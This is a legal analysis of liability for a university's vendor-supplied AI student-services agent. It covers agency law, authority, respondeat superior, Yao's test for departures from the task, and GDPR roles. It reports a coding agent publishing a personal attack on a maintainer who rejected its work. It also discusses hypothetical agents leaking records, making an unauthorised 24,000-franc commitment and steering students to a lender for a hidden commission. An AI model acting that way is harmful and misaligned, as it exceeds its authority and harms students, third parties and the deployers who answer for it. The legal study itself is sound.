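Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings Workday made on 10 November 2026, one opposing a class action and one asking the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge agency only job by job. It points out that each customer switches the features on and configures them. It also says that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March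 2027, and nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated against anyone.

*Mobley* is useful to the university only by analogy, because it concerns whether an outsider can sue the vendor, while the university's first worry is whether it is liable for what the vendor's service does. The statutes also cover employment, so they would not apply to the student-services agent unless it began screening applicants for something like campus jobs.

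A deeper difficulty is that the judge in the July 2024 order counted a lack of control in favour of holding Workday liable, whereas under section 1.01 of the *Restatement* it would count against agency. The judge distinguished an earlier decision that had protected individual supervisors from liability, partly because employers already keep supervisors under close control, while nobody had alleged that Workday was under its customers' "tight control". The same conflict appears in the spreadsheet example, where the vendor looks less like an agent in *Mobley* the more of the decision a customer makes through its own criteria, even though detailed direction by the customer is normally evidence of agency at common law.

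### Chang's argument about control

Chang's essay tries to close that gap, starting from *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), in which the Supreme Court applied the common-law meaning of a term that Congress had left undefined. If "agent" in the discrimination statutes also has its common-law meaning, the plaintiffs have to show control, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's proprietary decision rules or supervise them as they run.

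Chang calls the solution "Functional Control Inversion". The employer has handed over the moment-to-moment screening, but it can still end the contract, disable or reconfigure features, audit the results and override individual decisions. Chang concludes that these powers satisfy section 1.01, because the employer need not use them and they need not extend to professional judgment.

A customer who cannot see an AI agent's decision rules may still be directing it, because agency law has never required the principal to understand the work. A client may not know how a lawyer weighs two precedents, and a seller may not understand why an estate agent priced a house as she did, but both can give instructions that the professional has to follow. The analogy is limited because a lawyer can explain the reasoning when the client asks and has to answer to a professional body. An AI model cannot reliably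 do either, and its vendor may not understand the decision.

A better version of the objection leaves visibility aside and examines each power separately. The power to end the contract proves very little, since almost every customer has it, including customers of cleaners and electricity companies. Auditing produces information but doesn't instruct the vendor to do anything. Even that information may be limited, as Strydom reports that Workday successfully claimed legal privilege over its own bias testing of one of the disputed features. Overriding a result lets the employer make the final decision on an applicant, but the employer may be correcting the vendor's work without telling the vendor to change it.

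Of the four powers, reconfiguring matters most. If a customer can change the criteria in the middle of a hiring round and the software applies them to the next applicant, the change is very close to an interim instruction. A customer who can only switch a feature on or off looks more like the Priceline customer, who could bid or not bid. Chang is therefore right that hidden decision rules do not rule out agency, but wrong to treat the four powers as a package that any customer of such software holds, because their strength depends on what the settings let the customer change.

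If the plaintiffs rely on what each employer could reconfigure, they help Workday argue that a court must examine employers one at a time. The court's approach, which focuses on the function Workday's AI performs for every employer, is better suited to a group action but fits section 1.01 less closely.

Chang also says that whether a vendor should count as an agent depends on how much of the decision it makes. A company that supplies a searchable database of candidates makes none of it, so it is not an agent. Nor is a company that publishes a model's weights for others to download and run, because it has no arrangement with the employer. Recommendation software falls in between. Its vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never depart from the recommendations, but not if they really weigh them. At the university, a clerk who approves seven proposed waivers a day could be doing either, so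 it would be worth recording how often the clerk says no.

California's regulations take the functional approach. Since October 2025, the state's fair-employment rules have counted as an agent any person who takes on, for an employer, a job that employers have traditionally done themselves. The person can act directly or indirectly, and the rule still applies if an automated system makes all or part of the decision. The passage Chang quotes does not separately require control. It applies to a "person", so it covers the vendor and treats the software as the vendor's tool.

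The regulation, the court's orders and the plaintiffs' complaint are weaker evidence for their shared theory than Chang claims. Chang counts them as three independent sources that have converged, but the regulators finished their text after the July 2024 order, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had every reason to copy the language of a judge who had ruled for them. A regulation can also drop the control requirement because it is free to depart from the common law, so outside employment in California, the university's lawyers still have to find control.

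### Developers as hidden principals

So far the university has been the only candidate for principal. This leaves out the developers, whom Lee (2025) calls shadow principals in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*. Lee accepts that developers have only incomplete influence over an AI agent, but argues that their presence undermines the purpose of agency law. Lee still wants to keep the doctrine and adapt it.

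Cheong and colleagues go further and argue that the user has too little control over the software for it to be the user's agent, because several companies each control part of it.

Both arguments are strongest when the software is the legal agent and lose some force when the vendor is. Suppose the vendor is the university's legal agent and takes a commission for steering students with unpaid fees to a lender. Agency law has long forbidden agents to take a material benefit from a transaction without the principal's consent, and DeMott calls doing so a "garden-variety breach". The vendor could not easily get that consent by burying a line in the terms of service, because the agent has to disclose the important facts and the principal has to agree to a specific act or type of act.

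A principal also doesn't need exclusive control. A lawyer follows the client's instructions, the firm's policies and the rules of the court, and is still the client's agent. An auctioneer can represent the seller while placing a bid for an absent buyer. The test is whether the university's instructions have a real effect on the work, even though others also shape it.

However, this reply does not apply to the model company that supplies the vendor, and Lee and Cheong and colleagues are right about that company. It may never have heard of the university. It has not agreed to act for the university and takes no instructions from it, so two or three elements of agency are missing, yet its training choices influence every answer a student receives.

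Kolt thinks agency law is still a good guide to what can go wrong, such as an agent that knows more than its principal or serves someone else's interests. But Kolt also thinks the usual remedies of pay, supervision and the threat of punishment may work badly on systems that act at great speed for reasons nobody can interpret. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents more visible and to settle who is liable for them.

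Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are more optimistic in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025). They argue that the way software programs interact already offers means of restraining AI agents, possibly better ones than the rules for human agents, and that people remain responsible for what the software does. They see no need to give it legal personhood. The university's fee ledger partly supports their view, because it will reject a $501 waiver whatever the model's objective. But the ledger cannot detect misleading emails, so the university still needs the supervision that Kolt worries about.

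### What the agent has authority to promise

A principal is answerable for a deal its legal agent makes only if the agent had authority to make it. This authority comes in two forms.

Actual authority depends on what the principal has communicated to the agent. Under section 2.01 of the *Restatement*, the agent has it if, when acting, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act that way. Actual authority covers what the principal spelled out and what the job implies. In Open Casebook's example, someone asked to repair a car's brakes may use a wrench and perhaps order parts without further permission, but may not open a laboratory to develop a new kind of brake.

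Instructions to an AI agent, like those for the brake job, often state a goal and few limits. In an example Kolt borrows from Mustafa Suleyman, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any website, delegate part of the work or continue without checking back. The software has no beliefs for a court to assess, so the workable test is how a reasonable person in the vendor's position would understand the deployer's instructions.

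A principal can be liable for methods it did not tell its agent to avoid. DeMott describes a title insurance company that authorised a local firm to find it business. The firm gave unlawful gifts to estate agents and other middlemen, as was common in the trade. The insurer had to answer for the gifts even though its agreement limited the firm to expressly listed acts. A university that tells its agent to "resolve fee complaints quickly" should expect a similar argument if the agent resolves them generously.

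Apparent authority arises when the principal's words or conduct lead someone to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. The principal is then bound even if it had privately forbidden the act. The belief has to come from something the principal said or did, so an email from the agent saying "I am allowed to do this" would not be enough by itself. It would be much better evidence if the university put the agent on its website, under its own name, and invited students to ask it about fees.

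*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case of a company trying to disown such a statement. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot answered that a passenger could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

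British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and rejected it. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also thought a passenger had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another, so the link to the correct policy did not excuse the airline.

In *Moffatt*, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay compensation for negligent misrepresentation, because it had carelessly given false information on which Moffatt relied. The tribunal did not decide that the chatbot had authority to change the fare rules, so people overstate the case when they cite it, as they often do, as proof that a chatbot's promises bind its owner. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind US courts. But a US judge with similar facts would probably reach a similar result, through misrepresentation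 or apparent authority.

In the Davos case of 2026, an AI agent agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship. If the user had told the agent to buy a sponsorship and set no limit, it would be hard to deny that the agent had actual authority. If the user had asked only for information about the event, the agent would have lacked actual authority, and the organiser would have to argue that the user had made it look authorised, for instance by letting it write from the user's email account. The sum would also matter, because a reasonable organiser might want a person to confirm such a large commitment. UETA's rule that a contract can form without human review would help the organiser only if US law governed the deal, and even then it would not show that this user had agreed to be bound.

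In each of these situations, precautions are easiest to take before the message goes out. A spending limit in the payment system stops the agent from paying, but not from promising to pay.

### The university on launch day

By the first day of term, the university has tested the agent, the vendor has pinned the model, and the contract lets the university change the standing instructions at any time. The vendor company is probably a legal agent for part of what it does, though the software is not.

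| Element | Facts on launch day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assent | The university signed the contract and connected the agent to its records, email and fee ledger | Met |
| Acting on the university's behalf | The vendor's service answers students and waives fees in the university's name | Met for that work, but not for training models or planning updates |
| Control | The university can rewrite instructions, withhold waivers for approval and revoke the keys while the service is running | Probably met |
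| Consent | The vendor signed the contract and runs the service | Met |

Control is only "probably" met, for two reasons. First, a judge who follows the Ninth Circuit's instruction will look for control over the manner and means of the work, and the university cannot change the weights, the filters or the vendor's hidden text. Second, the contract could limit the university's control. DeMott recounts a case in which a coin collector told Sotheby's to keep a particular expert away from his sale. Sotheby's consulted the expert anyway and won, because the consignment agreement gave it complete discretion over whom to consult. If the vendor's terms give the vendor sole discretion over how the agent responds, the university's instructions could likewise turn out not to be binding.

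If the vendor is the university's legal agent, it owes the university loyalty and would have to disclose that lender's commission, but the university is bound by what the vendor's service does within its authority. A finding of no agency would help the university less than it might hope, because the emails would probably still count as its own under UETA.

The agent has actual authority to waive fees up to the $500 limit, and the university should expect to honour those waivers. The ledger will block anything larger, but the student may already have an email promising to cancel a $2,000 charge, and she cannot see the ledger's limit or the agent's instructions. The promise is not automatically enforceable, since US contract law usually requires that she gave something in return or relied on it to her detriment. A student who turned down a loan or registered for another term because of the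 email could well meet that condition.

If one reply in a thousand contained a promise like that, the university would send 20 of them a month. The simplest defence is to state the agent's limit where students type their questions and again in each email that mentions money. The notice would say that the agent can waive up to $500 and that anything larger needs written confirmation from a named office. A student who has read it will find it much harder to argue that she reasonably believed the agent could waive more. After *Moffatt*, a link to the fee policy would protect the university much less than this notice.

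## Employer liability: deciding whether the deployer controls how the work is done

The vendor is probably the university's legal agent on launch day, so the university will have to honour many of the promises that the vendor's service makes. Liability for the vendor's torts is a separate question. Suppose one of the vendor's engineers carelessly leaves a folder of student emails open to the internet. If the vendor were the university's employee, the students could get compensation from the university under respondeat superior, even though the university itself took reasonable care.

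Under section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, a legal agent is also an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of the work. This applies whether or not the agent is paid, so a vendor running a free pilot could in principle be an employee.

New Jersey Courts' *Agency* (2002), a model jury charge that the state revised in January 2025, describes an employee as a person "or other entity" performing services under another's control. This definition does not rule out treating a software company as an employee.

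Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, recounts that some nineteenth-century courts held whoever paid for the work liable, even if that person had hired an independent carpenter or mechanic. By the twentieth century, claimants had to show that the payer controlled the work, which gave businesses a reason to outsource risky work and avoid controlling how it was done. Jennifer Arlen and Bentley MacLeod, whom Van Loo quotes, complain that the rule discourages companies from using employees where they are most needed.

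### Scoring the vendor on the ten factors

Section 7.07 does not explain what counts as control over manner and means. Courts in several states, including New Mexico and New Jersey, still rely on factors from section 220 of the 1958 *Restatement*. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* reproduces section 220, which lists ten factors and lets courts consider others. The table applies the ten factors to the vendor company, assuming the vendor charges a monthly fee under a contract that calls it an independent contractor.

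| Factor | The vendor on launch day | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the details of the work | The university can rewrite the standing instructions and hold back waivers; the vendor controls the model, the filters and its own hidden instructions | Unclear |
| Distinct business | Sells the same service to many customers | Contractor |
| Whether such work usually has a supervisor | Clerks who answer students usually have one; firms that run software usually do not | Unclear |
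| Skill | Building and running an AI agent takes specialists | Contractor |
| Who supplies the tools and workplace | The vendor supplies the software and servers; the university supplies records, email and the fee ledger | Contractor, mostly |
| Length of the relationship | Open-ended | Employee |
| Payment by time or by job | By the month | Employee, weakly |
| Part of the hirer's regular business | Universities run student-services offices | Employee |
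| What the parties believe they are creating | The contract says "independent contractor" | Contractor |
| Whether the hirer is in business | The university is a large organisation with paying students | Employee, weakly |

Four factors favor treating the vendor as an employee, four weigh against it and two are unclear, but this count makes the vendor look more like an employee than it is. An outside payroll company would get the same result on length of the relationship, method of payment and whether the hirer is in business, and hardly anyone would call it an employee of its customers. The claimant's strongest factor is that answering students is part of the university's ordinary work.

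Courts weigh the factors rather than count them. In Arizona, as Potts explains, control is the primary test, and elsewhere it usually carries the most weight. Open Casebook contrasts a shop clerk, who works the owner's hours and follows the owner's instructions, with an electrician who brings his own tools to fix the lights. An AI agent's vendor sets its own prices and brings its own tools, like the electrician, but its software does a clerk's job all day. The result therefore depends on how much control over the "manner and means" of the work a claimant has to prove.

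### How much more control than agency requires

The difference is clearest in the farm-labour appeal, the Tenth Circuit's *Alfaro-Huitron v. Cervantes Agribusiness* (2020). In September 2011 a chile business in New Mexico signed an agreement with a labour contractor, WKI, which promised to supply 15 farm workers a day for four months. WKI hoped to bring the workers from Mexico, but the visa programme required it to offer the jobs to US workers first, and it hired some. Neither company gave those US workers any work, so they sued the chile business for breach of contract. The trial judge rejected the claim because the business had specified the result it wanted and left the methods to WKI.

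The appeals court held that the judge had applied the test for an employee. WKI could be an independent contractor and still be a legal agent with authority to hire. Control over an employee has to be "much more significant and intrusive" than control over an agent. The agreement specified the kind of workers, the crop, the number and the dates, and a jury could find that this was enough control to make WKI an agent. The court added that WKI's president had testified to being willing to follow a farm's instructions about where to recruit, and to replace any worker a farm did not want.

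On this view, the university's vendor could commit the university to a fee waiver without making the university liable for a careless engineer. Similarly, lawyers are both legal agents, through whom clients can settle a case, and independent contractors, who decide how to do the legal work.

The Tenth Circuit also pointed out that a principal can be liable for a tort within a legal agent's actual authority, even if the agent is not an employee. Section 7.08 of the *Restatement* extends this liability to torts an agent commits through apparent authority, such as misleading a customer. Most of the harm a student-services agent could do would come from statements in its emails, so a student who lost money because of a false statement might not need to prove employment.

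### Whether the gap closes

Chang argues that the difference between agency and employment is smaller than this. Chang concedes that some courts treat section 7.07 as more demanding than section 1.01, but argues that the gap closes once they recognise that an unused right of control is enough under both. On this reading, an employer that could direct how its software vendor screens applicants would meet section 7.07 even if it never did so.

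The Tenth Circuit had already held that an unused right of control counts, but that employment requires a higher level of control. These holdings are consistent because the tests differ in what the right must cover. For example, a homeowner who has never given her estate agent an instruction still has the right to refuse offers below $400,000, but that does not give her the right to dictate how the agent conducts viewings.

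Chang also quotes a comment to section 7.07 that "all employers retain a right of control, however infrequently exercised", but this doesn't imply that everyone who retains some right of control is an employer. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction supports Chang better, because it merges the tests by using "manner and means" to define every legal agent. However, this makes agency harder to prove, which would hurt the plaintiffs Chang wants to help.

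Chang's main argument still holds because the discrimination statutes in *Mobley* make an employer's agent directly liable, so the plaintiffs there do not need section 7.07. A student suing the university over the vendor's careless engineer would need section 7.07, and the powers Chang lists would not help her much. Even if the university can audit replies and end the contract, it does not control how the vendor secures its servers.

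### Whether monitoring makes a deployer an employer

Van Loo thinks technology is reviving respondeat superior by making contractors easier to control. Courts look for a power to police the contractor, which Van Loo divides into monitoring, giving instructions and punishing. Software makes all three cheaper. A bank can listen remotely to an independent call centre's conversations, and Amazon can follow its delivery contractors' routes through an app.

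Some courts have taken account of the new means of control that technology gives companies. For more than a century, cruise lines were not liable for negligent doctors on their ships. A federal appeals court abandoned that rule in 2014, partly because telemedicine let the companies supervise medical care from land. Courts had often found that taxi companies did not control their drivers, but in early rulings on assaults by Uber drivers they were more willing to see an employment relationship, citing Uber's use of passenger ratings and its limits on refusing rides.

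A university that logs every email from its AI agent can watch it more closely than a manager watches a clerk. It could have a second program check all 20,000 conversations a month and rewrite the agent's standing instructions the same afternoon it finds a problem. If Van Loo is right, a claimant can also use this prudent supervision as evidence that the university controls how the agent does its work.

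The argument is weaker for employment than for agency. Van Loo takes the three elements from a comment to section 1.01, which defines agency, and the Tenth Circuit would require more to call the vendor an employee. The university can also monitor only part of the vendor's work. It can read the replies, but it cannot watch the vendor choose a model or test an update. Van Loo notes that a claimant generally has to show control over the particular act that caused the harm, and courts have developed that requirement furthest in franchise disputes.

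### Franchisors and the activity that caused the harm

A franchisor sets many of the rules for a business that someone else runs. In *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen, Inc.* (2004), a man working at a franchised Arby's restaurant in Wisconsin walked off the job and shot his former girlfriend and her fiancé. The plaintiffs argued that the franchisee had supervised him negligently and that Arby's, as franchisor, was vicariously liable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a franchisor is vicariously liable only if it controls, or has the right to control, the daily operation of the specific part of the business that caused the harm. Arby's set many standards for its restaurants but did not control how this one supervised its staff, so it was not liable.

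The California Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), in which a franchisee's teenage employee alleged that her supervisor had sexually harassed her. Domino's had detailed rules for making and delivering pizza, but it was not liable because the franchisee hired, supervised and disciplined its own workers. The vote was four to three, which suggests that such cases can be close. By contrast, according to Van Loo, Missouri's highest court allowed a claim against Shell to proceed towards trial in 1996 because the company regulated a petrol station's daily activities and inspected it routinely.

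If courts treated the university like a franchisor, they would examine its control over each activity separately. Suppose the AI agent quotes last year's late fee because the university forgot to update the agent's standing instructions. The university fully controls those instructions. It has no control over how the vendor stores emails, so the vendor would be responsible if they were left in an open folder.

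The case is harder when an AI agent misapplies a correct instruction, because the university wrote the rule but the vendor runs the model that misapplied it. A claimant's lawyer would describe the activity as "answering students about fees", which the university directs in detail, while the university's lawyer would describe it as "running a language model", which the university does not direct at all. *Kerl* does not settle which description to use.

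The university should not expect as much leniency as franchisors get. Courts hesitate to treat a franchisor's quality rules as control over the franchisee's work, because they accept that a franchisor has to police quality to protect its trademark. A university does not have that justification when it tells an AI agent how to apply the university's own fee policy to its students.

### Lent workers

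The university's AI agent works within the university's operations while the vendor maintains it. This makes it more like a worker whom one employer lends to another than a franchisee, who runs their own business. When a worker is lent, courts must decide which employer is liable for the worker's mistakes.

In *Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909), a stevedore was loading cases of oil onto a ship and paid Standard Oil to hoist them with its winch and winchman. The stevedore's foreman signalled when to hoist and when to lower. The winchman lowered a load without waiting for the signal and injured one of the stevedore's men. The US Supreme Court held Standard Oil responsible because it had hired the winchman and only it could dismiss him. The signals showed when the men in the hold were ready, and the Court reasoned that by following them the winchman was cooperating with the stevedore, not taking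 the stevedore's orders.

The House of Lords reached the same result in *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v. Coggins & Griffith* (1947). A harbour board had hired out a crane with its driver, and the hirers could tell him what to lift but not how to work the controls. Under the contract, the driver was to be the hirers' servant, but the board was still liable to the man he injured.

A student who types a request to the university's AI agent is like the foreman giving a signal. She tells it what she wants, and nobody would treat her as its employer. The university has more control than the foreman did because it can also specify some of the method, such as requiring the agent to check the ledger before it quotes a balance. But the vendor still decides which model runs and can replace it overnight, much as Standard Oil could have sent a different winchman.

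These cases therefore favour leaving most, though not necessarily all, of the responsibility with the vendor. Under section 227 of the 1958 *Restatement*, a lent worker can serve one employer for some acts and the other for the rest. The later *Restatement*'s comments place liability on the employer in the better position to prevent the injury. That would often be the university if a badly chosen credential caused the injury, and the vendor if a poorly tested update did. Under *Mersey Docks*, a contract clause declaring whose "employee" the AI agent is would bind only the parties to the contract.

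### Treating the software as the employee

The lent-worker analogy treats the software as the worker. Current law treats software as a tool, but some scholars would make the analogy literal. Brady, in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis to treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company substantially benefits from it and substantially controls it. Brady objects that an AI system cannot go rogue as a person can, since it carries out the company's own design. That may be true of a bank that builds its own system, but the university did not design its AI agent, and the vendor's design might work against the university's interests.

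Under the section 220 factors, the software would fit the category of employee much better than the vendor does. It has no business of its own, it uses the university's records and email account, and it does work that a supervisor would normally oversee. If the software counted as an employee, the parties would then dispute whether a particular mistake fell within the scope of employment.

The 1958 *Restatement (Second) of Agency* sets four conditions for conduct to fall within the scope of employment. The conduct must be of the kind the employee was hired for, happen substantially within the authorised time and place, and be at least partly intended to serve the employer. If the employee used force on purpose, the employer must have had some reason to expect it. The simpler test in section 7.07 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* covers assigned work and any other conduct under the employer's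 control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

Lawyers call a small departure from assigned work a detour and a large one a frolic. A delivery driver who goes two streets out of the way for coffee is on a detour, and the employer is still liable for a crash. If the driver takes the van to another city to see a friend, that is a frolic, and the employer is usually not liable.

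Cheong and colleagues argue that this test does not suit AI agents because it was developed for human failings. Software does not get drunk, get tired or run personal errands. They cite a case in which a drunken seaman turned the valves on a drydock and damaged a ship. His employer was liable because such conduct by seamen was foreseeable and did not arise entirely from his personal life. It is hard to say what the equivalent conduct would be for a language model.

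They are right about motive, but courts can apply much of the test without it. Section 229 of the 1958 *Restatement* lists other considerations, including whether the employer had reason to expect the act, how far the act departed from the normal method, and whether the employer supplied the instrument that did the harm. In another case that Cheong and colleagues list, an employer was liable for an employee's lies to prospective customers because talking to customers was the employee's job. Answering students is likewise the AI agent's job.

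The bigger difficulty with section 7.07 is that it might not exclude anything an AI agent does. If an employee acts outside the scope of employment only when pursuing a private purpose, and software has no private purposes, then the university would be liable for everything the AI agent did. An AI agent that gave a classmate's records to a stranger with an urgent story would resemble a clerk fooled by a con artist. The employer would normally be liable in the clerk's case because the clerk was still trying to do the job.

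### Yao's test for departures from the task

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a way to identify a frolic without looking for a motive. Courts would use the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, tool calls and approvals. They would find the step that caused the harm and check four things:

1. Does the log contain a goal that a person set?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
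3. Was the step within the AI agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance because it was irreversible, affected an outsider or had legal consequences?

If the harmful step was an unauthorised means to the user's goal, Yao compares the AI agent to an independent contractor. A user who set only the goal is generally not liable for the means, and responsibility can pass to the developer or deployer that gave the agent too much freedom. If nothing connects the step to the goal, Yao calls it a frolic. The user's liability then ends and the developer faces strict product liability, so the victim has to prove a defect but not carelessness. Crossing a high-risk boundary shows that the system should have stopped and asked, but it does not determine which of the two categories applies.

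Suppose a student asks the university's AI agent about a late fee. It searches by surname, opens the wrong record and emails her a classmate's transcript. The email can be traced in the log through the search to her question, so the agent was not on a frolic, meaning a departure from its assigned work. The university's credential allowed the search. The disclosure could not be undone and affected a third party, and nobody confirmed it. Yao would probably ask who could have required confirmation, and both the university and the vendor could have. If the agent had instead started emailing students about a political petition, those emails would have no connection to the late fee, which would suggest a frolic.

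A single incident can also fall into more than one category. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, respond to other developers and write a blog. Yao considers the delegation ordinary, the attack a drift from the task, and publication without review a sign of a design flaw.

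Yao's test answers Cheong and colleagues' objection by changing what counts as a frolic, so that a court could apply the test to something with no motives. An employer is still liable when a human clerk makes a bizarre but honest mistake, because the clerk is still doing the job. Under Yao's test, however, the stranger the mistake, the more likely the user is to escape liability. The victim is no worse off if the developer can pay, but Yao acknowledges that some developers will not be able to.

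The test also mixes contract with tort. Yao applies the contractor test to the AI agent that agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship at Davos, and concludes that a general request for meetings should not authorise such a payment. The conclusion is sensible, but the sponsorship was a contract, so the user's liability depends on whether the agent had authority to agree to it. Control over how the work is done is the wrong test, as the Tenth Circuit explained to the trial judge in the chile case.

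Logs are weak evidence for either kind of claim. The vendor usually keeps the fullest log and may be the defendant. Yao suggests that courts should hold missing or selective records against whoever controlled the logging. Even a complete log may mislead, because its "stated subgoals" are text the model generated, and Cheong and colleagues cite research showing that such text is not a faithful record of how a model reached its answer. Tool calls are better evidence, especially if the university's own mail server and ledger recorded them too. Yao concedes that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

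### When a hirer answers for a contractor anyway

Even if the vendor is an independent contractor, the university can still be liable for some of the vendor's work. US law has several exceptions to the general rule against such liability, and some apply because of the university's own choices.

A hirer can be liable for choosing a contractor carelessly. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies this rule to AI agents, so a principal who does not take reasonable care in choosing an agent for a task can be liable for the resulting harm. If the agent passes subtasks to others, Gabison and Xian think negligent supervision is the better claim, because the principal did not make the later choices. They also assume that the principal has enough control for vicarious liability, which a university would dispute, but a claim for careless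 selection does not depend on that assumption.

The university tested its AI agent through August, which should help show that it chose carefully. But Rabanser and colleagues found low repeatability in every model they tried, so the tests would be weak evidence of this if the university asked each question only once.

Under section 414 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a hirer who keeps control over part of the work and uses it carelessly is also liable for physical harm that results. The usual example is a main contractor who keeps charge of safety on a building site. The university keeps control of the credentials that open student records. If it issued one that opened every address on file, and the AI agent gave a student's address to a violent former partner, her lawyer could use this rule to claim for any resulting physical harm without showing that the vendor was an employee.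 A student who lost only money would need a different legal basis for a claim.

Some duties stay with the hirer whoever does the work. Van Loo's traditional example is road construction, which is dangerous to the public. Answering questions about fees is not dangerous in that way, so a claimant would probably need a statute that imposes the duty. US courts used to find such duties in anti-discrimination laws fairly readily. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), however, the Supreme Court refused to read one into the Fair Housing Act, which did not mention such a duty, and applied ordinary vicarious liability rules. Regulators can be more demanding, and Van Loo describes how the US consumer-finance regulator has told banks to monitor their outside call centres and debt collectors for violations.

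### English law

English courts ask whether the wrongdoer was an employee or in a relationship "akin to employment". In *Barclays Bank v. Various Claimants* (2020), 126 people alleged that a doctor had sexually assaulted them during medical examinations that the bank required of job applicants and staff. The bank arranged the appointments and supplied the report form. The doctor was free to refuse work, had other patients and carried his own insurance. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank was not vicariously liable because he was in business on his own account. A vendor with many customers would almost certainly be in business on its own account too.

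In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v. BXB* (2023), the Supreme Court also warned against extending either half of the test too far. An elder had raped a member of the congregation at his home. The court accepted that his role was akin to employment, since he did the organisation's work under its direction and within its hierarchy. But it rejected the claim because the rape was not closely enough connected with what the organisation had authorised him to do as an elder.

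That "close connection" test would be easier to apply to software than section 7.07, because a court can compare an act with the authorised task without finding a private purpose. English law could also make an educational body liable for a contractor in another way. In *Woodland v. Essex County Council* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a school could not delegate its duty of care for a ten-year-old during a swimming lesson to the contractor that ran it. The reasoning depended heavily on the child's vulnerability and the school's custody of her, so it would be hard to extend to adults asking about fees.

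### The result on launch day

The vendor is probably an independent contractor as well as a legal agent on launch day. The university controls what the service may do with fees, records and email, and partly controls how it answers, but it has no right to direct how the vendor builds, tests, secures or updates the service. A US court would probably not find that the university controls the manner and means of the vendor's work as a whole, though under the approach in *Kerl* it could decide differently about a narrow activity that the university directs closely.

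| Event | Is the university vicariously liable? |
|---|---|
| The vendor's engineer leaves student emails open to the internet | Probably not, because the university does not control the vendor's security work |
| The AI agent gives a student the wrong deadline and she loses money | Quite possibly, through apparent authority, whether or not the vendor is an employee |
| The AI agent emails a classmate's transcript to a student | Probably not under section 7.07, but the university may have been careless in issuing so broad a credential |
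| The vendor's hidden instructions steer students towards a lender that pays it | Not as an employer, but possibly through apparent authority if the emails mislead students |

If a court ever treated the software as the university's employee, the wrong deadline and the transcript would both fall within the scope of its work. The university would then be liable for each one if the same mistake by a human clerk would have been a tort.

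The university could bring its relationship with the vendor closer to employment by controlling how the vendor works, for instance by approving each engineer or dictating how the vendor tests its models. It can be strict about what reaches students without most of that control. Requiring 30 days' notice of an update and limiting a credential to the record of the student who has logged in both leave the engineering to the vendor.

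## Data-processor rules: deciding whether the vendor acts only on instructions

Leaving the engineering to the vendor helps the university avoid liability as an employer, and the GDPR allows a processor to choose its own servers and software. But the processor may not decide what the personal data are for, and it may use them only as the controller instructs. If the university leaves too many of these decisions to the vendor, the vendor may no longer count as a processor for some of its uses of the data.

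Suppose applicants in the EU send 1,000 of the 20,000 monthly requests. Most contain a name and some exam results, and a few mention an illness to explain a missed deadline. The GDPR gives health data extra protection, and the agent will handle some of this data even if nobody planned for it.

The standard guide to the two roles is *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR*, from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data-protection authorities of the EU countries. The EDPB consulted on a draft in 2020, adopted the final text in July 2021 and made minor corrections in September 2022. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the authorities that make up the board also issue the fines for breaching the GDPR.

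### The checks in order

Four articles of the GDPR set the rules. Article 4 defines controllers and processors, and allows several organisations to be joint controllers. Article 28 lists what the contract between a controller and a processor must contain. Under Article 29, the processor may process the data only on the controller's instructions, unless EU or member-state law requires otherwise. The exception does not cover US law, which creates a problem for a US vendor that receives a subpoena. Article 82 lets people claim compensation for harm that an infringement causes.

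A deployer can turn these articles into six questions.

1. Who decided that this processing should happen, and why?
2. Who decided which data the agent uses, whose data they are, how long anyone keeps them and who sees them?
3. What instructions has the deployer given the vendor, and where are they written down?
4. Which other companies handle the data for the vendor, and did the deployer agree to them?
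5. How can the deployer check the answers?
6. If an applicant suffers harm, whom can she sue?

The answers about purpose and data determine whether the vendor is a processor. A missing contract usually does not change its role, since the EDPB accepts that a company can be a processor without a written contract. But both companies are in breach if they don't have one, and a regulator can fine either of them.

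A company can also be both a controller and a processor, because the test applies to each use of the data separately. The vendor is a controller for the names and phone numbers it keeps to bill the university, but it can still be a processor for the applicants' emails.

### Purpose and essential means

Only a controller can decide the purpose of the processing. Any processor has to make some choices about how it works, so the EDPB reserves only the "essential means" for the controller. These are the type of data, the people they concern, how long the data are stored and who receives them. A processor may decide the rest, such as which software to use or the details of its security measures, but the controller has to know about the means and approve the main security features.

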